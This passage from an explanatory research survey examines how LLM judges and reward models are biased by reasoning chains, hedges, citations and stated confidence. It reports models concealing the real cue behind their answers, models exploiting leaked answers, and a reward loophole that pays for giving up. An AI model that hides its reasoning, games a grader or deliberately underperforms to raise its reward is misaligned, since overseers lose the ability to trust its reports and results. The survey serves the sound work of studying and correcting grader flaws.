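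Llama 3.1-8B is an exception. With the reasoning, it rejected 2 correct answers instead of 14 and accepted 49 wrong answers instead of 52. Its performance without the reasoning was close to chance, so the reasoning may have given it information that the better judges already had.

### Reasoning from a stronger model

The strong judges were no longer cautious when DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the answers and reasoning. Only 46.4% of its answers to Natural Questions were correct, but all six judges accepted more answers when they saw the reasoning. GPT-4o's false-acceptance rate rose from 17% to 87%, and Claude's from 12% to 63%.

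Claude also rejected more of the correct answers, 22% instead of 8%. Its d′ works out at 2.6 without the reasoning and 0.4 with it, while GPT-4o's falls from 2.5 to 0.7. These drops are far larger than any in the Qwen3-8B results, and changing the judge's threshold would not fix them.

Seeing the reasoning lowered GPT-4o's overall acceptance rate by 3 percentage points when Qwen3-8B wrote it, but raised the rate by 7 points for Qwen3-14B, 5 for Qwen3-32B and 39 for DeepSeek. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. They did not test this directly, and the answers also differed between generators, so the quality of the writing may not fully explain the results.

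Claude's results also vary in ways that are hard to explain. When shown no reasoning, it accepted 43% of Qwen3-8B's answers but only 14% of Qwen3-14B's, even though Qwen3-14B's were correct more often. Its exact rates therefore deserve less weight than the pattern across all six judges.

Longer and better reasoning does help judges on easy problems. On GSM8K, DeepSeek's reasoning chains again made all six judges accept more answers. Because 95.6% of the answers were correct, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge rose from 66% to 95%.

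People who can't check an answer seem to respond much like the weak judges. In a user study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that reasoning traces made participants more likely to accept a model's answers, correct or not.

### Irrelevant sentences in the reasoning

Natural reasoning chains differ in many ways at once, so Tu and colleagues also edited them directly. They added four irrelevant general-knowledge statements, for example that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days and that adults typically have 206 bones. In other versions they made some or all of the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. They put the statements at the start or end of the chain and did not change the answer.

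This experiment used a different sample of Natural Questions, in which 44.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. The table shows the percentage of all answers that each judge accepted. "False" is the version that the paper labels as entirely false.

| Judge | No chain | Original chain | True, at start | True, at end | False, at start | False, at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 47.6 | 76.2 |
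| Qwen3-14B | 62.8 | 87.4 | 58.0 | 81.6 | 53.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 85.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 | 71.6 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 23.4 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Four true sentences at the start lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate for answers with reasoning from 91% to 61%, slightly below its rate for answers without reasoning. Llama 3.1-8B's verdicts barely changed with any of the edits.

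The strong judges were affected most. DeepSeek accepted only 1% of the answers when the true sentences appeared at the start, so it must have rejected at least 98% of the correct ones. GPT-4o must have rejected at least 59% of them. Their sensitivity to flaws in a chain is a weakness here because the flaws do not affect the answer.

Inserting the true sentences makes the reasoning chain less coherent and relevant. Tu and colleagues describe this as a test of fluency, but each sentence is fluent on its own. The result resembles JUPE's finding that a rationale taken from another question makes judges stricter.

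False statements usually lowered acceptance further. With the sentences at the start, Qwen3-8B accepted 61% of answers when the sentences were true and 47.6% when they were false. But the effect did not grow steadily with the number of false statements. GPT-4o accepted 13.4% of answers when one statement was false, 7.8% in the version labeled as having three false statements and 23.4% in the version labeled as entirely false. Inaccurate labels may partly explain this, since the paper's printed text for the last version still correctly calls the Pacific the largest ocean.

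The same sentences generally did more damage at the start than at the end. The researchers suggest that an early problem discredits everything after it, while a late one leaves the earlier steps intact, as might happen with a human reader.

### Judges that reason before giving a verdict

Tu and colleagues allowed only a one-word verdict, so their results might understate what a judge can do when it has time to check the work. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested three judges that reason before giving a verdict on whether a mathematical solution is sound. The researchers started from 720 solutions with correct final answers and made small edits by fixed rules.

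When they changed only the final answer, so that it no longer matched the working, acceptance fell from 93% to 18% for DeepSeek V4-Flash and from 98% to 34% for Qwen3.6. They then replaced the correct value with the same wrong number wherever it appeared in the working. This added errors to the solution but made the working agree with the answer, and acceptance rose to 25% and 54%.

The third judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, did not show this rise. It accepted 71% of the solutions where only the final answer was wrong and 62% of those where the wrong number appeared throughout.

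Another edit changed a number in the middle of the working but left the final answer correct. None of the judges became measurably less likely to accept these solutions. The two larger judges evidently checked closely whether the working agreed with the answer, but they did little to check the intermediate steps, even when allowed to reason.

*Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in pairwise grading, testing 17 models in all. An invented argument was added for the worse option in each pair. The reasoning models were less affected on factual questions, but the ordinary models did better on pairs that tested human preferences. A brief endorsement of the wrong option misled the judges more than a multi-step argument for it.

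The problem also affects the grading of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming the Judge* that an agent's stated reasoning can mislead judges even when its actions stay the same.

### Should the reasoning count when only the answer matters?

Tu and colleagues ask whether a judge should let the reasoning affect its verdict at all. Their judges had to assess only the final answer, so a judge that followed this instruction strictly would give the same verdict regardless of how good the reasoning was. But it would also ignore any evidence the reasoning contains.

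The researchers point out that correct reasoning usually leads to a correct answer, but flawed reasoning can too, as when crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4. They think this happens partly because developers mostly train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right, with little direct supervision of the steps. A judge that rejects every answer with flawed reasoning will therefore reject some correct answers.

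Estimates of how many correct answers come with flawed reasoning vary widely. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 237 solutions that three frontier models wrote for hard physics questions. They found a reasoning error in 24 of the 154 solutions with correct answers, or about 16%. They counted any false claim in the working as an error, even if it had no effect on the result.

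*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The average was 55% on GSM8K and 68% on HotpotQA, two of the datasets that Tu and colleagues used. The two studies define a flaw differently, so the gap isn't due only to the models. But if flaws are anywhere near this common in Qwen3-8B's chains, the strong judges may have wrongly rejected some correct answers because of real mistakes in the reasoning. Tu and colleagues did not collect the judges' reasons, so their results can't show whether this happened.

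They also doubt that a judge can assess the reasoning reliably if it can't tell whether the answer is correct. They argue that assessing a chain is usually harder than judging the answer alone, because it requires knowledge of the subject and the ability to check every step. This argument is more convincing for factual questions than for simple arithmetic, where a false step is easy to spot. A judge that can't identify who appears in the "21 Guns" video may also be unable to identify the song's album, and then it couldn't detect where the chain first went wrong.

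## Confident wording and displayed sources

A response can make an answer look credible without giving reasons for it, by stating it flatly, claiming certainty or naming sources. JUPE's persuasive arguments used some of these devices, but always alongside reasoning. Other experiments have changed only the expressed confidence or the displayed sources, so any change in the score comes from the presentation.

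### Early tests with hedges and confidence scores

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on human preferences. The questions were about countries' capitals, and the responses used 30 phrasings that language models often produce. Plain statements ("It's...") scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones ("I'm 100% certain it's...") scored 0.82, and hedged ones ("I'm not sure, maybe it's...") scored −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the plain and hedged averages implies a 99.7% chance that a person would prefer the plain statement.

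People's recorded preferences were much less lopsided. In the datasets used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the responses people preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected. This comparison is rough because the responses also differed in many other ways, which would dilute the effect of a hedge. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected responses.

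A grader that doesn't know the answer has some reason to mark down hedged answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers given with certainty were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. But hedging is useful evidence only while models hedge honestly, and if training rewards plain statements, a model can drop the hedge and keep the wrong answer. Readers then lose a warning they would have used. In a trivia game, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with explicit certainty, but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones.

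In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) expressed confidence as numbers instead of phrases. They took pairs of responses from the benchmark RewardBench, one better than the other, and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each response. In one test, they compared two copies of the same response, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the copied response was the better or the worse of its pair. When the worse response had the high score and the better response had the low one, the models picked the worse response much more often than they did without scores.

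To correct this, Leng and colleagues trained a reward model to favour high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. They then used it to train a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 6.4 points smaller than after ordinary training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. The method needs no answer key, so it can be widely used. But its labels show which response is preferred, so a persuasive wrong answer could still be rewarded for high confidence.

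Hedges can also mislead LLM judges that are given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added hedges to existing answers and gave the judges a reference answer. Llama 3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain, but only 47.8% when they were hedged. It rejected 46.8% of wrong answers when they were plain and 87.2% when they were hedged. These rates imply that hedging made the judge far stricter (its criterion rose from −0.86 to 0.60) and somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ fell from 1.57 to 1.08).

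Some of the hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a small model might misclassify such answers as refusals. The larger Llama 3-70B was much less affected, accepting 94.8% of the plain correct answers and 91.8% of the hedged ones. Human judges did not show the bias against hedged answers.

### Five reward models and a hedged answer

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether newer reward models still penalise hedging. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...", using both correct and wrong answers. If r is the reward, a model that is capable at the task should rank the four responses like this:

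r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct)

Correctness comes first in this ranking. A hedge may lower a correct answer's score slightly, but the answer should still rank above any wrong one. A hedge should raise a wrong answer's score because it at least gives the reader some warning.

Three of the five reward models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. One was built on Llama 3.1-8B and ranked first on RewardBench2, a newer version of RewardBench. The other two were built on Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI made the fourth model, also from Llama 3.1-8B. The fifth was the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. The questions were mostly multiple-choice and covered school mathematics, academic subjects, general reasoning and factual knowledge.

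A reward model with no bias for or against hedging would score a hedged wrong answer above the direct version about half the time. The leading Skywork model did so on 0.7% of the school mathematics questions and 2.4% of the academic ones. The other models also usually scored the direct wrong answer higher. The only exception was the Allen Institute's model on PlausibleQA, a factual dataset with especially plausible wrong options, where it scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time.

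The models were also less accurate at picking correct answers when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The leading Skywork model chose the hedged correct answer only 46% of the time, averaged over the four datasets, which is slightly below chance. In best-of-N selection, such a model would often choose a direct wrong answer over a hedged correct one.

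The grader favoured direct wording largely regardless of whether it recognised the correct answer. It scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one on 98% of the questions where it ranked the plain answers correctly, and on 94% of those where it ranked them wrongly.

### Taking the hedge out of the score

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models without retraining them. A reward model converts the question and response into a long list of numbers, the vector h, and computes the score from it. The researchers collected these vectors for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed the part of each vector that lies along p:

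h′ = h − (p · h) p

The reward model computes its score from h′ as before, so two responses whose vectors differ only along p now get the same score. The researchers estimated p from 500 examples for most datasets and 1,172 for the most varied dataset.

The table shows results before and after the correction. The first two columns of results are averages over the four datasets, calculated from the paper's figures. The last column shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct answer is hedged.

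| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost to hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 34% → 46% | 40% → 49% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 5% → 60% | 28% → 60% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 13% → 64% | 53% → 74% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| Allen Institute | 26% → 70% | 52% → 75% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1-8B | 5% → 60% | 46% → 72% | 27.1 → 0.8 |

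The correction almost eliminated the accuracy penalty, but it can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, so the OpenAssistant model still performed at about chance. The models' scores also didn't fully match the ideal ranking, since many direct wrong answers still scored above hedged ones. Hedging affected the scores less than before, leaving a moderate preference in the right direction. For example, the leading Skywork model now favoured the direct correct answer 65% of the time when it ranked the plain answers properly and 39% when it did not.

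The correction did not noticeably harm the models' general performance, as their average accuracy on RewardBench2 was 70.1% both before and after. Where the original and corrected models chose differently on that benchmark, GPT-5.1 rated the corrected models' choices as expressing more uncertainty, so the effect extended beyond the fixed phrase to more ordinary responses.

Explicit confidence labels were harder to correct. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and recorded which label earned the highest reward. Ideally, a model would favour "high" on questions it gets right and "low" on those it gets wrong. For the Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the favoured label and being right from 0.18 to 0.39. For the leading Skywork model, removing them lowered the correlation from 0.35 to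 0.13, probably because those directions also carried information about correctness. Removing them at half strength left it at 0.35. A developer would therefore have to tune the strength for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

The method also could not reduce sycophancy, or agreement with users' wrong suggestions, without side effects such as less agreement with their correct ones.

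### Responses that display sources

Source titles and citation markers can make an answer look checked. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave judges pairs of responses with the same answer, evidence and reasoning. One response in each pair also had a citation block that only repeated the evidence under source labels. For instance, both responses to a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality said yes and noted that the two men were American.

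The judges had to choose the better response overall or declare a tie. On 200 pairs from HotpotQA, they chose as follows:

| Judge | Cited version | Plain version | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.8% | 0.0% | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.9% | 0.2% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 47.2% | 0.3% | 52.5% |

So the option of a tie did not remove the preference by itself. Financial questions gave similar results.

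Extra length doesn't explain the judges' preference for responses that display sources. When the researchers padded one response with text that had no citation structure, the judges chose the unpadded one at least 92% of the time. Responses with evidence text but no source labels never won. Responses with source labels but not the full evidence blocks won 59% of comparisons for GPT-5.5, 28% for Claude and 10% for DeepSeek.

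I hesitate to call all of this an error. The graders were asked which response was better overall, and a reader who wants to check a claim might reasonably prefer the one that names its sources. That preference becomes an error when the score is supposed to measure only the answer's correctness.

The preference for cited responses nearly disappeared when judges were instructed to assess correctness first, use the completeness of the support as a tiebreaker, and give no credit for citation formatting or source titles. In a separate set of 400 comparisons between full responses with and without citations, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version 371 times under the ordinary instruction. Under the correctness-first instruction, it chose the cited version twice and declared a tie in the other 398 comparisons. Claude's count fell from 147 to 0. DeepSeek chose the cited version only 4 times under the ordinary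 instruction, so its preference evidently depends on how the responses are laid out.

The instruction had a drawback when the responses differed in substance. In another 100 pairs, both responses gave the correct answer, but the one with citations left out a step needed to support it. In 91 of these pairs, two human annotators agreed that the plain response was better. The table shows how often each judge chose the plain response.

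| Judge | Ordinary instruction | Correctness first | Tie required when answers are equally correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 79% | 15% |

The low figures in the last column are expected, since judges given that instruction were told to ignore differences in the reasoning. The drop under the correctness-first instruction is a failure, because judges were supposed to use the missing step as a tiebreaker. Claude and DeepSeek apparently gave too much weight to the warning about presentation and called many of these pairs equal.

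Zhao and colleagues avoided most of that loss by splitting the job into two calls. The first call summarizes each response's answer, supporting facts, reasoning and gaps, and removes the source labels. The second compares the summaries. With this method, judges chose the more complete response 97% to 100% of the time, but it cost more than five times as much as a single call. The first call also does part of the grading, because it lists missing support.

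There is less evidence that citations lead judges to accept wrong answers. When the researchers put a wrong final answer in one response and a correct one in the other, the judges chose the correct response in 93% to 98% of comparisons under a two-call procedure. But in their example, the altered response still includes the evidence for the original answer, so the contradiction is easy to spot. A wrong answer with real-looking sources that appear to support it would be a harder test.

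### Paying for honest confidence

Removing a bias against hedging stops a reward model from penalizing caution, but it doesn't give the model being trained an incentive to be cautious when it should be. A developer with an answer key can create that incentive directly by having the model state an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, then basing its reward on both.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared several such rewards. One, which they call Brier-1, combines a point for correctness with the Brier score, a long-established penalty for inaccurate forecasts:

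- Correct answer: 1 − (1 − c)²
- Wrong answer: −c²

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being correct.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The expected reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being correct. This holds for any true probability p, because the expected reward simplifies:

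p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term penalizes any gap between c and p, and is zero when they are equal. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The usual RLVR reward does not depend on the stated confidence, so it does not train the model to make that confidence accurate.

A grader that rewards only accurate confidence can favor useless answers. Brier-1 avoids this by also giving a point for correctness. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being correct has an expected reward of p², so it also gains by raising p. Without that point, the reward is −(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. An honest model with a 60% chance of being correct then has an expected reward of −0.24, but it can get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and accurately reporting zero confidence in it.

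The Brier-2 reward doubles the Brier penalty but keeps the point for correctness, which creates the same loophole on harder questions. If the chance of being correct is p, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. At 30%, the expected reward is −0.12 for trying and 0 for giving up.

Tan and colleagues trained three small models with these and other rewards. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA from which they removed two of the supplied sources, so some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. Log-1 combines a point for correctness with a logarithmic penalty, and an honest attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above 65%.

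| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier-1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results fit the theory well. Brier-2 reduced the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But the loophole did not always matter. Brier-2 barely affected accuracy on one mathematics dataset but reduced it to almost nothing on another.

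Training on correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, and Brier-1 generally brought confidence closer to accuracy. But Qwen3-4B, trained on the modified HotpotQA, declined to answer 25% of the hard questions under Brier-1 and 6% under the correctness-only reward, and its accuracy on them was 18.9% instead of 21.3%. This may be because Brier-1 gives an expected reward of only 0.01 for an answer with a 10% chance of being correct, when the model states its confidence honestly. Whether declining more often is a fault depends on how much a user minds a wrong guess.

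A model's stated confidence can also fail to match the rest of its response. In a few training runs, confidence settled at around 10% for hundreds of steps even as accuracy improved. In one response, the model correctly named a television production company and said the answer came directly from a source, but gave its confidence as 10 out of 100. The researchers think the model had misread the scale as running from 0 to 10. The problem mostly disappeared when they repeated the runs.

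All of this depends on the answer key. If an AI grader decides which answers count as correct, the confidence that scores best is the chance that the grader will accept the answer. With a grader as lenient as the JUPE average for plain justifications (87% of correct answers accepted and 70% of wrong ones), a model with a 40% chance of being correct would score highest with a stated confidence of 77%.

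## Reward models and reasoning that is coherent but unsound

A solution's steps can agree with each other and still be unsound. Suppose Jeff's work is 3 miles away and he walks there and back five times a week. A solution that takes the distance as 8 miles, doubles it to 16 and multiplies by 5 to get 80 contains no contradiction, but it starts from the wrong distance. A reward model that only compared the steps with each other would accept it.

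Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, edited the input to reward models to find out which parts of it affect the score. They used one outcome reward model and three process reward models, all open and trained to predict whether a mathematical solution is correct. They measured the effect of each edit as |r − r*|, where r is the original score and r* is the score after the edit.

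### Taking a worked solution apart

A correct solution to Jeff's problem has two steps: 3 + 3 = 6 miles a day, and 6 × 5 = 30 miles a week. The edits were:

- deleting the question
- deleting the first or the last half of the steps
- deleting all the steps and leaving only the final answer, 30
- replacing the question with one from another problem
- replacing the numbers in the question with random ones, without touching the solution

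For the smallest of the four reward models, which has 1.5 billion parameters, deleting the question changed the scores least. Deleting the last half of the steps often changed them more than deleting the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed them most of all the deletions. Replacing the question with another had a moderate effect, and changing the numbers had a larger one, especially on the grade-school problems of GSM8K.

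Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent more than whether it solves the problem. Whether an answer such as 30 is correct depends on the question. If the score barely changes when the question is missing, most of it must come from the solution alone, where a reward model can check whether the steps follow from one another.

The weak point in this argument is that a solution usually repeats the facts in its question. The step "Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back" states the distance, and the next step includes the five trips. Deleting the question therefore removes very little information, so even a reward model that checked whether the problem was solved would give nearly the same score without it.

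The best-of-N results are a better test. A Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each question. The table shows average accuracy over four mathematics datasets.

| What the reward model received | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Question deleted | 32.2% | 31.1% |
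| First half of the steps deleted | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Last half of the steps deleted | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Another problem's question | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Selection with the outcome reward model added 10.4 points. Deleting the question reduced that gain by 3 points, as did deleting half the solution. Substituting the wrong question eliminated the gain entirely, so the reward models must use the question when they have one.

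A perfect grader would also do badly when given the wrong question, because none of the eight solutions answers it. All of them deserve a low score, so its choice among them would be close to random. The same is true when the numbers in the question are changed, because a solution that uses 3 miles is wrong once the question says 8 and should score lower.

The absolute difference |r − r*| does not show whether the reward rose or fell. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) repeated three of the edits on two 7-billion-parameter process reward models and recorded the direction of the change. Changing the numbers lowered the average score by 0.85 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and by 0.45 for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the question lowered it by 0.07 and 0.20, respectively. Swapping in another problem's question also lowered both averages.

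Newer reward models trained on general preferences also depend on the prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) reports a margin of 3.16 points for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B when responses are paired with random prompts. The margin shrinks to 0.51 if the input lacks its usual end marker, so a formatting error can make a reward model's scores seem to depend very little on the question.

Only a narrower version of the original claim holds. These models compare pieces of text, including the question when they have it, and detect inconsistencies. That would catch the 8-mile solution but might miss a false step that contradicts nothing nearby. It also doesn't show how the model that wrote the solution actually reached its answer.

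### The same answer with and without the real reason

In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) compared responses that gave the same answer but differed in honesty. They added a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, to multiple-choice questions and kept the cases where a model switched to the cued option. The models got most of these questions right without the cue, so the new answer was usually wrong.

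Some responses mentioned the influence. When asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders, one model wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit, added that it should respect the professor's choice, and answered Hohokam. Another response asserted that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders, without mentioning the professor.

Chua and Evans sampled each model ten times per question and obtained pairs in which one response hid its real reason and the other did not. They had no access to the reward models that developers use, so they asked GPT-4o to act as one and rate each response separately from 0 to 10, with higher ratings for following the user's instructions. Excluding ties, the response that hid its real reason got the higher rating in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which of three reasoning models had written them. A reward based only on the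 final answer would have been the same for both responses in every pair.

Two of the cues came with an instruction not to be swayed by them, so admitting the influence meant admitting to breaking the instruction. But GPT-4o also preferred the concealing response for the two cues without such an instruction.

Coherence may explain part of the preference, because the honest response argues for one option and then picks another, while the concealing response reads as a consistent argument. Honest responses were also usually longer, and a rule that always chose the shorter response would have picked the concealing one 69% to 82% of the time. The experiment can't show whether the graders penalized honesty, length or inconsistency, but training a model on such ratings would push it toward concealment in each case.

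The direction of the effect is the same throughout, but its size is uncertain. Rates in the paper's breakdown by cue range from 65% to 100%, and those for the Qwen model are all at least 84%, which doesn't fit the model's overall rate of 71%.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, found a similar pattern in trained reward models. They gave Llama 3.1-8B an algebra problem and a "math book" that included its solution, and told it not to use the solutions. A Skywork reward model gave correct answers high scores when the response didn't mention the book, and lower scores when it acknowledged using it. This is reasonable based on the text alone, since the second response shows that a rule was broken, but the reward model cannot detect a violation that the response leaves out.

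Using that reward model to pick the best of 16 responses raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Most of this gain did not come from extra cheating. Replacing the book's solution with an unrelated one lowered accuracy by 18.8 points without selection and 15.0 points with it, so the selected responses depended slightly less on the forbidden solution. In a second task, on gender stereotypes about professions, the corresponding gap grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points.

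To fix this, they ask the model the same question without the forbidden material and tell the reward model whether the answer changed. In both tasks, this made the model less likely to give misleading explanations.

### Answers reached from a leaked hint

In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train small models on questions that leaked the answer, for example by using it as the question's index number. The models earned higher rewards as training went on, but they had learned to rely on the leak and failed when it was missing or misleading.

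The researchers sorted the responses into four classes:

- **Faithful-true:** the model gets the right answer without a hint.
- **Faithful-false:** the model gets a wrong answer without a hint.
- **Shortcut-true:** the model gets the right answer only when the hint is there.
- **Shortcut-false:** the model follows a wrong hint to a wrong answer.

They took equal numbers of responses from each class and scored them with two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, including the Llama-based one that Fein and colleagues tested for its bias against hedging. They set the acceptance threshold to make the accepted responses as accurate as possible. In mathematics, the share of accepted responses that were correct was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share that were faithful. In code, the gap was 7.15 points.

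Zhang and colleagues interpret the gap as a preference for shortcut reasoning, which they think often reads more fluently than honest work. The gap is weak evidence of such a preference. On this balanced set, a perfect judge of correctness would accept both correct classes and nothing else, so 100% of its accepted responses would be correct and 50% faithful, a gap of 50 points. A grader that accepted responses at random would have no gap. A gap of 9.4 points could therefore come from a mediocre judge of correctness with no preference for shortcuts.

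Some of the rationales in the paper are not fluent. In one example, where the prompt stated the answer, the model calculates that a girl owns 119/18, or about 6.61, teddies. It then changes this number to 6 and reaches a total of 60 mascots. As a final check, it states that 17/6 is approximately 3/7. A grader that followed the arithmetic could easily reject this solution.

Reading a model's responses is evidently not always enough to detect shortcuts. When GPT-4o looked for shortcuts in the responses of a model trained on leaked answers, its F1 score was 0.62 in mathematics and 0.38 in code. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.

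The researchers' own detector measures when the model becomes sure of its answer. After each reasoning step, it makes the model answer immediately and records how concentrated the probabilities for the next word are. A model that is working the problem out tends to grow confident gradually, while one that already has the answer is confident from the start. The detector's F1 scores on the same two tests were 0.90 and 0.75.

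When the detector flagged a response, the researchers appended a sentence warning that it was probably inconsistent with the model's internal decision-making. With the warning, the responses that the reward models favoured were 8.28% more faithful, and accuracy did not fall. A plain warning worked better than one that gave a probability. The method requires the probabilities of the model that wrote the response, so someone grading a closed model through its public interface may be unable to use it.

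### Process reward models and plausible wrong steps

Process reward models should be less likely to reward unsound reasoning, because they score every step. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compiled results for five graders on PRMBench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect steps, in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. The table converts their figures into error rates, discriminability (d′) and the criterion (c, which is lower for more lenient graders).

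| Grader | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 69% | 5% | 1.18 | −1.09 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 79% | 5% | 0.90 | −1.25 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 49% | 17% | 0.99 | −0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 17% | 1.16 | −0.37 |
| GenPRM-7B | 26% | 48% | 0.70 | 0.29 |

Qwen-PRM-7B accepts far more wrong steps than GPT-4o does, but the two have almost the same d′. Most of the difference between them is leniency, which a developer could reduce by moving the threshold. The low d′ is harder to fix, and even with a neutral threshold, Qwen-PRM-7B would accept about 28% of wrong steps and reject about 28% of correct ones.

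Agrawal and colleagues trace the leniency to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of labelled solutions, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because one error makes a whole solution wrong even if most of its other steps are correct. A model trained on such data to label each step separately learns that "correct" is usually the right guess.

They also work out what this does to best-of-N selection. Suppose a grader simply accepts or rejects each response. Let p be the share of responses that are correct and α the grader's false-acceptance rate, and assume for now that it never rejects a correct response. With enough samples, selection amounts to drawing from the accepted responses, so the chance of ending up with a correct one approaches

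p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If 30% of the responses are correct and the grader accepts half of the wrong ones, the limit is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or 46%. More samples can't raise it. Cutting α, the share of wrong responses the grader accepts, to 10% raises the limit to 81%.

A grader that never accepts a wrong response but rejects half of the correct ones would accept 15% of all responses, all of them correct. With 16 samples, the chance that it accepts at least one is 93%, and this approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. False rejections alone therefore only slow the search. If the grader also accepts some wrong responses, false rejections lower the limit too, because they reduce the share of accepted responses that are correct.

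The α in this formula applies to whole responses, so the 69% for single steps can't be used as its value. Real reward models also give graded scores, which means the result depends on which responses score highest rather than on a single acceptance rate.

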